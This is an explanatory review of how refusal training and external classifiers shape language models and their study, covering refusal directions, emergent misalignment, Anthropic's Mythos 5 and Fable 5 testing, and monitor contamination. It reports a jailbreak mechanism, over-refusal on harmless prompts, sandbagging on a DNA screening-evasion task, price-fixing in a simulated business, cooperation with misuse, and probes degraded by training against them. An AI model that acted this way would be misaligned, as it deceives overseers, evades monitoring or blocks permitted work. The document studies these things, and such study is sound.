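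Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each trained model, as Arditi and colleagues had, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Every training method produced a direction different from the starting model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain imitation and ORPO but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

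They then asked which parts of the network produce a refusal, using a method called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces the activations in one place with those from a harmless prompt. If L is the model's preference for starting with a refusal over starting with an answer, the effect of the patch is

Δ = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful).

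If L is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 1 after the patch, then Δ is (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.5. The patched location therefore accounts for half of the difference. A negative Δ means that the component normally works against refusal.

In every model the effect was largest in the late layers, but the components responsible varied. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. In Llama, the strongest component after plain imitation was an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning it was an MLP block that promoted refusal (0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO both spread the effect evenly across the components tested, while training with reasoning concentrated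 it unevenly in MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after every training method.

Some of this detail is fragile. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was unstable after training with plain imitation or ORPO (average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39) but very stable after training with reasoning (0.93). An even spread across components would make the rankings unstable, because many components would be nearly tied. The measurements were also noisy. In two runs with the same software and hardware, the same Gemma model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run but not the other.

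Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method gave all three properties they wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, that researchers can strengthen without damaging the model's other abilities, and that they can correct with small, targeted edits.

To test the second property, they pushed activations towards refusal and measured each model's score on 200 MMLU questions. After plain imitation, the Gemma model stayed at 53% to 55%, while the Llama model fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero when the push was doubled. They read this as evidence that refusal overlaps with factual recall in Llama but not in Gemma. The difference may partly reflect the size of the push, because activations differ in scale between the models, and the same push can disturb one far more than the other. To test the third property, they edited single attention heads in two models, but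 this didn't usefully improve safety in either.

The claim that the three properties conflict is less precise than the measurements behind it. The main objection to training with reasoning is that writing out reasons takes more computation, which isn't one of the three properties. The objection to ORPO is its false refusals, although the Gemma model trained with ORPO kept its MMLU score when the researchers changed the strength of refusal. The study supports only the narrower claim that none of nine trained models did well on everything. All nine had 8 to 9 billion parameters and learned from a fixed set of examples. The study left out online methods, in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from scores on them, although companies use these methods as a standard part of training assistants.

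### Does the change stay local?

Different refusal circuits would matter less to a researcher studying chemistry if refusal training left the chemistry alone. One reason to think it might is that the changes to the weights are small, but a small change can have a long reach. Take one weight matrix W inside the network, which turns an activation vector h into W·h, and suppose that training adds the simplest possible change, built from two vectors a and b. The output becomes

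W·h + a(b · h).

The size of the change does not determine how many behaviours it affects. If h is at right angles to b, b · h is zero and the output is unchanged. But if nearly every prompt produces some activity along b, the same change adds some of a to nearly every output.

Jain and colleagues found something close to the harmless case. They built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with an object, because a task such as "design" can be safe for one object (a cycle) and unsafe for another (a bomb). They trained small transformers to follow these instructions, then to reject the unsafe combinations. The safety training changed the MLP weights minimally, and the changes mainly moved unsafe inputs towards the weight matrix's null space, the set of inputs it maps to zero. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Jailbreaks worked because their activations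 resembled those of safe inputs, so the new transformation did not affect them. The small models rejected a request by producing a single special token, which is much simpler than writing a refusal, but experiments on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters provided some corroboration.

Factual knowledge also seems to survive post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions by patching activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", to map which layers and words carried the fact. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of roughly 0.98 to 0.998, though the method sets the weaker half of the range to zero and rounds the rest, so it could miss small differences. Activations that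 carried a fact in the base model still worked when the researchers put them into the post-trained model. Moving activations from the post-trained model to the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

Du and colleagues also found that post-training changed the refusal direction but hardly changed the direction separating true statements from false ones. A refusal direction from the post-trained model influenced the base model, but one from the base model had little effect on the post-trained model. This fits the evidence that base models already have some disposition to refuse, which post-training then reorganises. However, these changes can't be attributed to refusal training alone, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and much else, any of which could have produced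 the new representations.

The strongest evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the models had apparently generalized from something about the intentions of the code's author rather than from the code itself.

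To explain this, the same paper reports that harmful data from four unrelated domains all draw on a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. Keeping activity out of those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Two other results also point to existing structure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and found that three of the five most important attention-head locations recurred in all of them.

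Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect and how robust it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and distinct from weakened refusal, but calls the reason for its breadth an open question. It also reports that the effect appears even when fine-tuning adds only a change of the simple a-and-b form above. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises earlier explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the effect's robustness. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In one case, a few good examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, but the length of the responses largely explained the result.

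None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, but they show that a small, narrow change can alter a model's general character. A researcher therefore can't conclude that refusal training has only local effects just because it makes small changes to the weights. If training on harmful code leads a model to imitate the kind of author who would write it, training on thousands of apologetic refusals might also affect the kind of author it imitates, but this is conjecture.

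The table above gives more direct evidence that refusal spreads. Plain imitation raised Llama's false refusals on XSTest from 6.0% to 59.6%, even though four-fifths of the training prompts were harmless. The starting figure may be a little low, because the test counts stock refusal phrases that the model may not use before this training. XSTest's harmless prompts are also chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the result shows that refusal spread to similar requests but doesn't show whether it reached ordinary chemistry.

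Links between refusal and other traits can be hard to detect. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers, which flatter or validate the user, and found that the models then gave in more often when a user pressed them to help with something harmful. Limiting how much sycophancy the largest model learned reduced its sycophantic answers by 62% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but raised its refusals of plain harmful requests by only 2.1%. In another version of that model, however, the intervention restored about 95% of the refusals lost under pressure. Someone who tested only plain requests could easily have missed the link between the two traits.

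The cleanest test of whether refusal training makes only local changes would be to train one instruction-following model further, once with refusals and once without, and compare how the two resulting models handle ordinary tasks. Jain and colleagues came closest, but they could fully separate the training stages only in their small artificial models. On Llama, they compared pretrained models with finished chat models, as Du and colleagues mostly did.

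### Different inside, or harder to study?

A refusal-trained model differs internally from the model it came from, and two refusal-trained models can differ from each other. Neither difference makes a model harder to study. Nguyen and colleagues used the same tools on all nine of their trained models and got an interpretable result from most of them. But researchers do have to repeat work, because they can't assume that a direction or circuit found in one model will be there in the next. Finding a direction, at least, is fairly quick, as Arditi and colleagues needed about an hour to select one in their largest models.

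Refusal training makes a model harder to study when it interferes with what a researcher wants to measure. The obvious case is a refused test question, but it could also interfere inside the network if refusal and ordinary knowledge use the same components. Results from Llama weakly suggest that this happens and those from Gemma suggest otherwise, so a researcher would have to check the particular model.

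There is also a good argument that refusal training adds something worth studying. A trained-in refusal is a disposition of the model, and researchers can look for its causes as they would for any other. Refusal is unusually convenient to study because the outcome is close to yes or no and large collections of harmful and harmless prompts already exist. Researchers can also subtract the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones to find a direction that both predicts refusal and can be used to control it.

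That convenience has helped researchers explain particular failures. Arditi and colleagues examined a nonsense string that makes a small Qwen model comply when added to a harmful request. The string draws the attention of the heads that normally write to the refusal direction, so those heads attend less to the request. This is a mechanical account of why a jailbreak works, though only for one string and one model. Aziz and colleagues used their diagnosis to repair a failure. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, they set a threshold on the harm signal and strengthened or weakened the signal accordingly, without changing the weights. The gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

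Other dispositions have proved harder to understand. Researchers haven't agreed on what causes emergent misalignment, and in the largest model that Wang and colleagues studied, random directions could reduce sycophancy as much as the direction they had selected to reduce it. By comparison, refusal is among an assistant's better understood behaviours. A developer who left refusal to classifiers would remove a behaviour on which interpretability researchers have made real progress and leave the model's less understood dispositions in place.

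Researchers can use a refusal direction to choose which activity inside the model to watch, and patching to find which components matter for refusal. Neither explains how the model determined that a request was harmful, and a classifier's score doesn't explain it either.

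## Is the model behind a classifier really unaltered?

A classifier that only scores text or reads activations does not change the model's weights. But in the assistants that companies release, other safety work has usually shaped the model behind the classifier.

### One set of weights, two products

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, or attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers flagged requests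 instead, and the app tells the user.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is close to a controlled test of the same weights with and without the extra classifiers. Fable 5's benchmark scores are broadly comparable to Mythos 5's where the classifiers don't fire, and similar to Opus 4.8's where they do. We would expect this if the classifiers only decide which model answers. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the two "the same model under the hood", with classifiers added on top of Fable.

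Some safeguards that companies add after training work differently. At launch, Fable 5 treated requests about building frontier AI differently from other flagged requests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the original system card as saying that the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations as it runs. Arditi and colleagues did much the same to make chat models refuse harmless requests. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With either method, the file of original weights can stay identical while the model's computation changes.

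Users got no notice of this. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic switched to the visible fallback or refusal it uses for the other topics. A researcher therefore needs to know not only that the weights are the same, but also that nothing intervenes in the computation between the prompt and the answer.

### What had already shaped the model

Someone who switches off every classifier around Fable 5 gets the weights from the end of training. Anthropic had already shaped the model in several ways by then, and switching off the classifiers doesn't undo that.

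A classifier can affect a model long before release if developers use it to filter the training data. Anthropic's system card lists classification among the methods the company used to clean and filter data throughout training, but doesn't say what the filters removed. OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card* describes using safety classifiers, along with the company's content moderation service, to keep harmful or sensitive material out of the training data. If the filters remove certain chemistry texts, the model may never learn what was in them. A researcher who later finds that the model lacks this knowledge could easily mistake a gap in the data for a limit on what such a model can learn.

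Mythos 5 was also trained on synthetic data from other models, which can pass on those models' habits. For example, ChatGPT output that leaked into training data may have led base models to refuse requests.

Anthropic followed pretraining with what it calls "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. Some of this is the instruction tuning that every assistant needs, but training a model to have a particular character also affects refusals. Under the constitution, Claude should think about everyone who might send a given message, as in the household cleaners example. A model that has learned to do this will probably hesitate over some requests. This makes it hard to define a model "without refusal training", because a developer could delete every refusal from the training data and still have a model that sometimes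 refuses.

Finally, Anthropic trains models directly to refuse harmful requests, which it calls harmlessness training. The system card says that Anthropic has outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, such as versions with this training, versions without it, or both. Anthropic can therefore leave harmlessness training out, but it has to make a separate version of the model to do so, because turning off the classifiers doesn't undo the training.

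Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5, with the "harmlessness safeguards removed", for expert red-teaming, for trials of how much the model helps people plan attacks, and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It ran the final model only on biology tests that were "not prone to refusal-based underperformance". Anthropic could presumably have run all of these tests on the final model without a classifier, so trained-in refusals were probably the reason it didn't.

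The system card also describes Mythos 5 as "without safeguards, reflecting the model's underlying capabilities". In context, this means without Fable 5's extra safeguards, not without safety training.

Companies do have less trained models internally for a while. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development, unlike the ones customers use, may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. The released model differs from these because it has had more training, not because of a classifier.

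Even undoing all the later training (Δ in the earlier formulas) would leave a model shaped by safety decisions, because the base weights θ reflect whatever the developer filtered out of the pretraining data.

### Do better classifiers lead to fewer trained refusals?

The premise that a classifier leaves the model unaltered would matter more for science if good classifiers led developers to train fewer refusals, because the classifier would then replace training that changes the weights. But no developer appears to have said that it trained fewer refusals because it had a classifier, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a matched comparison of models trained with and without a classifier to rely on.

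One reason a developer might keep refusal training light is to sell the same weights in two configurations. Anthropic plans to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology, and its first partners use the model to defend software. If the weights themselves refused most of that work, the vetted version would be of little use. Anthropic avoids this problem by putting the restriction in Fable 5's classifiers, so it may have trained Mythos 5 to refuse less in those fields. This is an inference from how the products work, and Anthropic hasn't said that it did. Its decision to use a helpful-only version for the sensitive biology tests suggests that some refusals remained.

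Another reason comes from a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compared two classifier systems guarding different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues considered this difference a minor problem because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. If that is right, trained-in refusals add relatively little in the fields the classifier covers, and a developer could cut back on them with little loss of protection. But swapping one safety-trained model for another doesn't test what happens when the safety training is gone. The models in the study also still refused some attacks, and the researchers used extra filters to exclude refusals when they graded about 7,000 jailbreak attempts.

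Developers' statements about their recent models suggest that they are keeping refusals. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. OpenAI also said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to these models. Evidently it didn't see those safeguards as a reason to leave the refusals alone. OpenAI didn't say in the quoted statement how it made the adjustment, but further training is the obvious way.

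In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them, and that both alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model reaches more people. Alignment covers much more than refusing harmful requests, but a company that thinks this way is unlikely to remove a working layer because another has improved. Suppose a classifier misses 1 attack in 100 and the model's own refusals stop half of those. Removing the refusals would double the number of successful attacks, however good the classifier is. A security team would want a strong reason to accept that, and making the model easier to study may not be one.

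Mythos 5 is an example of protection moving into the weights. Anthropic found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its app puts before each conversation. Like a classifier, that fix does not change the weights, but Anthropic says it is working to address the problem in training for future models. This is probably because a person in distress needs a careful answer, and a classifier can only block an answer or pass the conversation elsewhere.

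Fable 5's new classifiers cover only a handful of subjects, which limits how much refusal training a developer could drop. The system card reports separate tests of how the model handles child safety, eating disorders, elections and influence campaigns. Even if a classifier made refusal training unnecessary in biology, the developer would still need the model to behave well in these other areas, and training for them might also change how it responds to biology questions.

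In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though in longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. A developer that relied more on its classifiers might produce a model like that, but so might any change in training that went slightly wrong. Anthropic doesn't connect the result to classifiers.

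In a proper test, two teams would start with copies of the same base model and the same post-training plan, one expecting a strong biology classifier to guard its model and the other expecting none. If the first team chose to train in fewer biology refusals, researchers could then measure whether its model was any easier to study. An easier test would track how often each generation of models refuses biology questions with any classifier turned off, before and after the developer introduced classifiers. Developers already have these models, but the test would be weaker because everything else about training also changes between generations.

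### How a detector can start to shape the model

Even when a classifier starts out separate from the model, the developer can later use it in training. Its score is a single number, which is the form of reward that reinforcement learning needs, so rewarding the model for answers that the classifier scores favorably is a natural step.

A model can earn that reward by producing less harmful content or by producing the same content in a form that scores lower. Training reinforces whatever lowers the score, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against a probe can make that probe unreliable, although a newly fitted probe can usually still find the concept.

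This would make the model harder to study in two ways, even though the developer could still truthfully describe the detector as external. The safeguard would now be in the weights, as with refusal training, and the detector would be less useful for studying those weights.

A developer can run a detector during training without training the model on its scores. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its use of activation classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these classifiers inspect every token a model produces in the monitored work, which includes reinforcement learning with tools for OpenAI's more capable models. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation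 within 30 minutes. The article doesn't mention the scores affecting the model's reward. The scores could still influence the model indirectly if staff respond to an alert by changing the training tasks or going back to an earlier copy. But that influence should be far weaker than a reward on every answer, because it depends on a few human decisions.

OpenAI already has a guideline against this kind of contamination for another instrument, the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that,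 under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not have access to the model's reasoning. A grader is a program, often a language model, whose scores help to set the reward. Without access to the reasoning, it can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

A company that means to keep an instrument out of training can easily let it in by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had been able to see models' reasoning during some of its training. The company found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the affected models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the AI safety group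 Redwood Research, mostly agreed with the analysis. The incident is mildly reassuring about small mistakes of this kind.

The same rule would make sense for misuse classifiers, at least for a developer that wants to use them as scientific instruments. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* contains no such rule. Cunningham and colleagues instead suggest integrating classifiers more tightly with language models in future work, because this could make the system more robust. They propose training models to resist obfuscation and feeding classifier signals into sampling, the step at which the system picks each next token from the probabilities the model has computed.

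They don't specify how this would work, but a simple version would multiply each token's probability p(y) by a penalty that depends on its harm score s(y):

p′(y) = p(y) · exp(−λ · s(y)) / Z,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, and that their harm scores are 3 and 0. With λ = 1, the first token's probability drops to about 17%. The weights haven't changed, but the answer is no longer the one the model would have written by itself, and the developer could see that one only by running the model again without the penalty.

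### When the premise holds

The premise that classifiers leave the model alone holds when three things are true:

- The safeguard only reads, blocks or reroutes. It doesn't rewrite the prompt, steer the activations, attach extra weights or change the sampling.
- The developer doesn't use the detector's scores as a reward, or to choose what the model trains on.
- The developer hasn't trained the model to be easier for the detector to read.

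A developer can check the first of these directly by running the same prompts with the classifiers on and off and comparing the probabilities the model gives each possible next token, both before and after any adjustment the system makes to them. The probabilities should match, apart from the small numerical differences that can appear between any two runs. The other two conditions concern the model's training history, so checking them requires records of what the graders saw and how the developer selected the data.

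Even when all three hold, they establish only that removing the classifier and changing nothing else would leave the model the same. The model is easier to study than a refusal-trained one only if the developer also left out some refusal training that it would otherwise have done.

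## What can a developer's own testers learn under each approach?

Before a company releases a model, its testers try to find out what the model could help people do. They can run the weights without classifiers and train special versions of it, which outsiders usually can't do. If classifiers make a model easier to study, these testers should be the first to benefit.

### Will not or cannot

Suppose testers give a model 100 questions about making a toxin, and it answers 15 correctly. The score s depends on how often the model refuses, r, and how often it succeeds when it tries, q:

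s = (1 − r) · q.

A score of 15% could come from a model that tries every question and knows little (r = 0, q = 15%), or from one that refuses four questions in five and knows a great deal (r = 80%, q = 75%). The second model needs much stronger protection than the first.

Counting the refusals helps only a little. Testers who score only the answered questions have to assume that the refused ones were about as hard, but a model is presumably most likely to refuse the most dangerous ones. Some refusals are also hard to spot. A model trained on safe completions may answer in general terms and leave out the details, which a grader could easily mistake for ignorance.

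In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so its response did not show whether it could. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign needs, so the model apparently lacked the ability too. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and uses simulated people as targets. Testers who saw only refusals would not have known there was anything to investigate.

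The model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has information its answer leaves out. In some tests of Mythos 5, including a few on child safety, Anthropic found that the summary of the reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer withheld. But if the reasoning reaches a refusal early, the information may never appear there.

Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse or get blocked. When testing its June 2026 release, Anthropic chose among three versions, depending on what it wanted to learn.

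| Version | What it is | Main uses in testing | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Final weights with classifiers and fallback | What the public will experience | Opus 4.8 writes some of the answers |
| Mythos 5 | Final weights with classifiers off | Cyber tests, AI research tests, some biology tests, most alignment tests | Trained-in refusals |
| Helpful-only variant | An earlier version with refusals trained away | Expert red-teaming and tests on known biological weapons | Differences in training, leftover reluctance |

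### Switching the classifiers off

Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off because it wanted to measure the underlying model and what vetted partners could use. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build a working attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for progress. Mythos 5 earned an average of 10.75 flags, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. In a similar test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

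Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Mythos 5 also made 410 attempts (41 flaws, five tries each, under two sets of conditions), so Anthropic probably let the model finish and recorded where the classifiers would have stepped in. If so, testers could use the same runs to measure both what the model could do and what the classifiers would catch. With trained-in refusals, they would need a second model to measure both.

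Anthropic did not publish cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that its classifiers fire consistently on these tests, so Fable 5 should perform almost identically to Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged requests. This is probably close to the truth, but a measurement could differ, because if the classifiers fire on turn 27, Opus 4.8 may continue from 27 turns of work by a stronger model.

Testers can also learn which component produces a behaviour by switching components on and off one at a time. Anthropic sent both configurations single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 avoided facilitating the harm in 97.09% of cases and Fable 5 in 96.94%, a difference within the margins of error. The classifiers made no measurable difference to this average, as expected, since they cover only a few subjects. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded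 appropriately 54% of the time and Fable 5 58% of the time, each with a margin of error of 14 points. Adding the Claude app's system prompt raised Fable 5's rate to 96%.

Mythos 5's 97.09% also shows that a bare model can still refuse. Refusals don't seem to have affected the cyber tests. Anthropic checked 500 transcripts of Mythos 5 working on cyber tasks for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and none of those it discussed individually was a refusal of a cyber task.

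One possible explanation, raised earlier, is that Anthropic trained fewer refusals into Mythos 5 in the fields that Fable 5's classifiers cover. That would be good evidence for the legibility argument. But the tests themselves may explain it equally well, because building an exploit for an already patched bug looks like ordinary security research and designing a way to acquire a pathogen does not.

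### Why most alignment tests use the bare model

Anthropic's alignment assessment tests for problems such as hidden goals, deception and willingness to undermine safeguards. In its main automated audit, an AI investigator works through about 1,450 scenarios, inventing users and tools as it goes. It can rewind a conversation or insert replies that the tested model never wrote. Another model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic repeated the audit with a different investigator, for about 2,900 investigations in all. It ran the audit on Mythos 5 without classifiers.

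Anthropic says it wants to assess the model itself rather than the products that contain it. This makes sense for most of what the audit measures. A classifier for biology or hacking isn't designed to detect a hidden goal, and whenever it fired, the fallback would replace the model being tested with a different one. Anthropic also updates its classifiers on a different schedule from its models, so it describes some of its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June 2026. Results for the model without classifiers don't go out of date when Anthropic changes a classifier.

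To test for misuse, Anthropic ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on, because what a malicious user can get depends on the whole system. The investigator was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, since an ordinary assistant might refuse to play the attacker. It used only scenarios meant to elicit misuse and could take at most 50 actions in each. It carried out about 440 investigations each on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, with each model behind the misuse classifiers Anthropic was using at the time.

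Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than the other two models. In more than half of its conversation transcripts, at least one request fell back to Opus 4.8. Its score therefore measures two models and a set of classifiers working together. Opus 4.8 did worse when tested alone, so having Opus answer the flagged requests can't fully explain the better result. Fable 5's underlying model may have handled the remaining requests well, or the classifiers may have interrupted attacks that would otherwise have built up over several turns.

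Running Mythos 5 through the same 440 or so investigations would help distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic reports this audit only for the three guarded systems. The main audit can't substitute for that test because it used more scenarios, a second investigator and different limits.

Testing Fable 5 can still show how the model behaves without classifiers, as long as the classifiers never fire during the test. Andon Labs, an outside company, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and found that it proposed price-fixing to its competitors. Anthropic notes that nothing in this test triggered the fallback, so the behaviour came entirely from the Mythos 5 weights. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how other evaluators had to separate "untouched" tasks from those that Opus 4.8 had partly answered.

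### Building a helpful-only variant

Switching off the classifiers was not enough in biology, where Anthropic tests for two levels of danger. The first, CB-1, is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, is that it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

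The automated CB-1 tests directly involve dangerous work. In one, the model has to design DNA fragments that assemble into a harmful virus but get past DNA suppliers' screening. Fully trained models tend to refuse some of these tests, so Anthropic gave them to the helpful-only variant.

The CB-2 tests avoid the problem by measuring similar skills on harmless tasks. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. In another, it predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. Anthropic could test the final Mythos 5 unmodified because these tasks don't call for refusal.

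The strongest CB-2 evidence also came from a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The task required expertise that would also be useful for making a weapon, but it didn't cover every step, so success on it doesn't establish how much the model would help someone make one.

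Where testers can't replace a harmful task with a harmless one, they depend on the variant. The difference between its score and the final model's has several causes:

S_variant − S_final = A + B + C.

Testers who compare a model with a variant whose refusals have been removed want to measure only the effect of removing them. The results can also reflect other differences in training and side effects of the removal method. Both could matter for Anthropic's variant, which came from an earlier stage of training and had its harmless behaviour "trained away". Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the variant's performance with that of the final Mythos 5, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

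For the classifiers, the corresponding difference is between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Training doesn't contribute to this difference, because both have the same weights, but the fallback model does.

Anthropic checked whether removing the refusals had changed the variant's character. It ran about 1,450 shorter investigations each on the variant and the final model. Much like the final model, the variant rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. But it was less consistent, because it often recognised that an AI shouldn't cooperate with misuse and then cooperated anyway. Its apparent wellbeing, which the audit also scores, changed noticeably too. Overall, it seems to have fared better than some of the helpful-only models described earlier. The audit tested behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the variant had lost any scientific ability.

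### The variant can hold back too

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, to avoid extra restrictions. Testers would then underestimate what it can do. Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts to look for sandbagging and ordinary reluctance. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only variant on CB-1 tests. The rest came from the final Mythos 5, 500 on cyber tasks and 240 on tests of AI research.

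Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored every transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of holding back and for anything else unusual. Researchers then read each transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. There were nine:

- In six, the variant considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task but decided to make a proper effort.
- In two, it intended not to try too hard to make DNA fragments that evade screening.
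- In one, a model decided not to use a trick that would have unfairly improved a program's measured speed.

Only eight of the 1,700 transcripts were doubtful, but the check can find only reluctance that the variant wrote down or that showed in its work. The grader, another Claude model, may also have missed some cases.

The two DNA transcripts bring back the problem the variant was supposed to solve. In one example, the variant wrote itself an instruction not to optimise for evading modern screening tools, then warned that its design wouldn't work against them. A tester can't tell from this whether the variant could have produced a better design. The weaker design may not have come from reluctance, because Anthropic points out that making fragments harder to detect can also make them harder to assemble, and that models make the same trade-off when they are only trying to complete the task.

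The overall score on that test doesn't settle the question. Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos 5 designed viable DNA for only 2 of 10 target pathogens with at least one screening method, and doubted that differences in these scores would carry over to real life. Scores can also fall for mundane reasons. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below Mythos Preview's 0.81, because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points.

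Anthropic gives three reasons to think the variant's reluctance had little effect on the company's conclusions. The variant generally helped even when it voiced concerns. It also tended to point out the weaknesses in its own work, so a human expert would probably notice any hesitation and push past it. And several of the most important results came from harmless tasks, where reluctance shouldn't arise.

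The third reason is the strongest, but it supports the conclusions about new weapons more than those about known ones. For known weapons, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching safeguards anyway, so a somewhat low score would have made little practical difference.

### What changed in September

Anthropic used much the same methods to test biology for the September 2026 release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It again used an earlier helpful-only version for red-teaming and the other tests that refusals would have distorted, and ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. The introduction to its biology results seems to contradict this by saying that all of the evaluations used the final version. Anthropic defines helpful-only versions as having no safeguards, but this one still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks.

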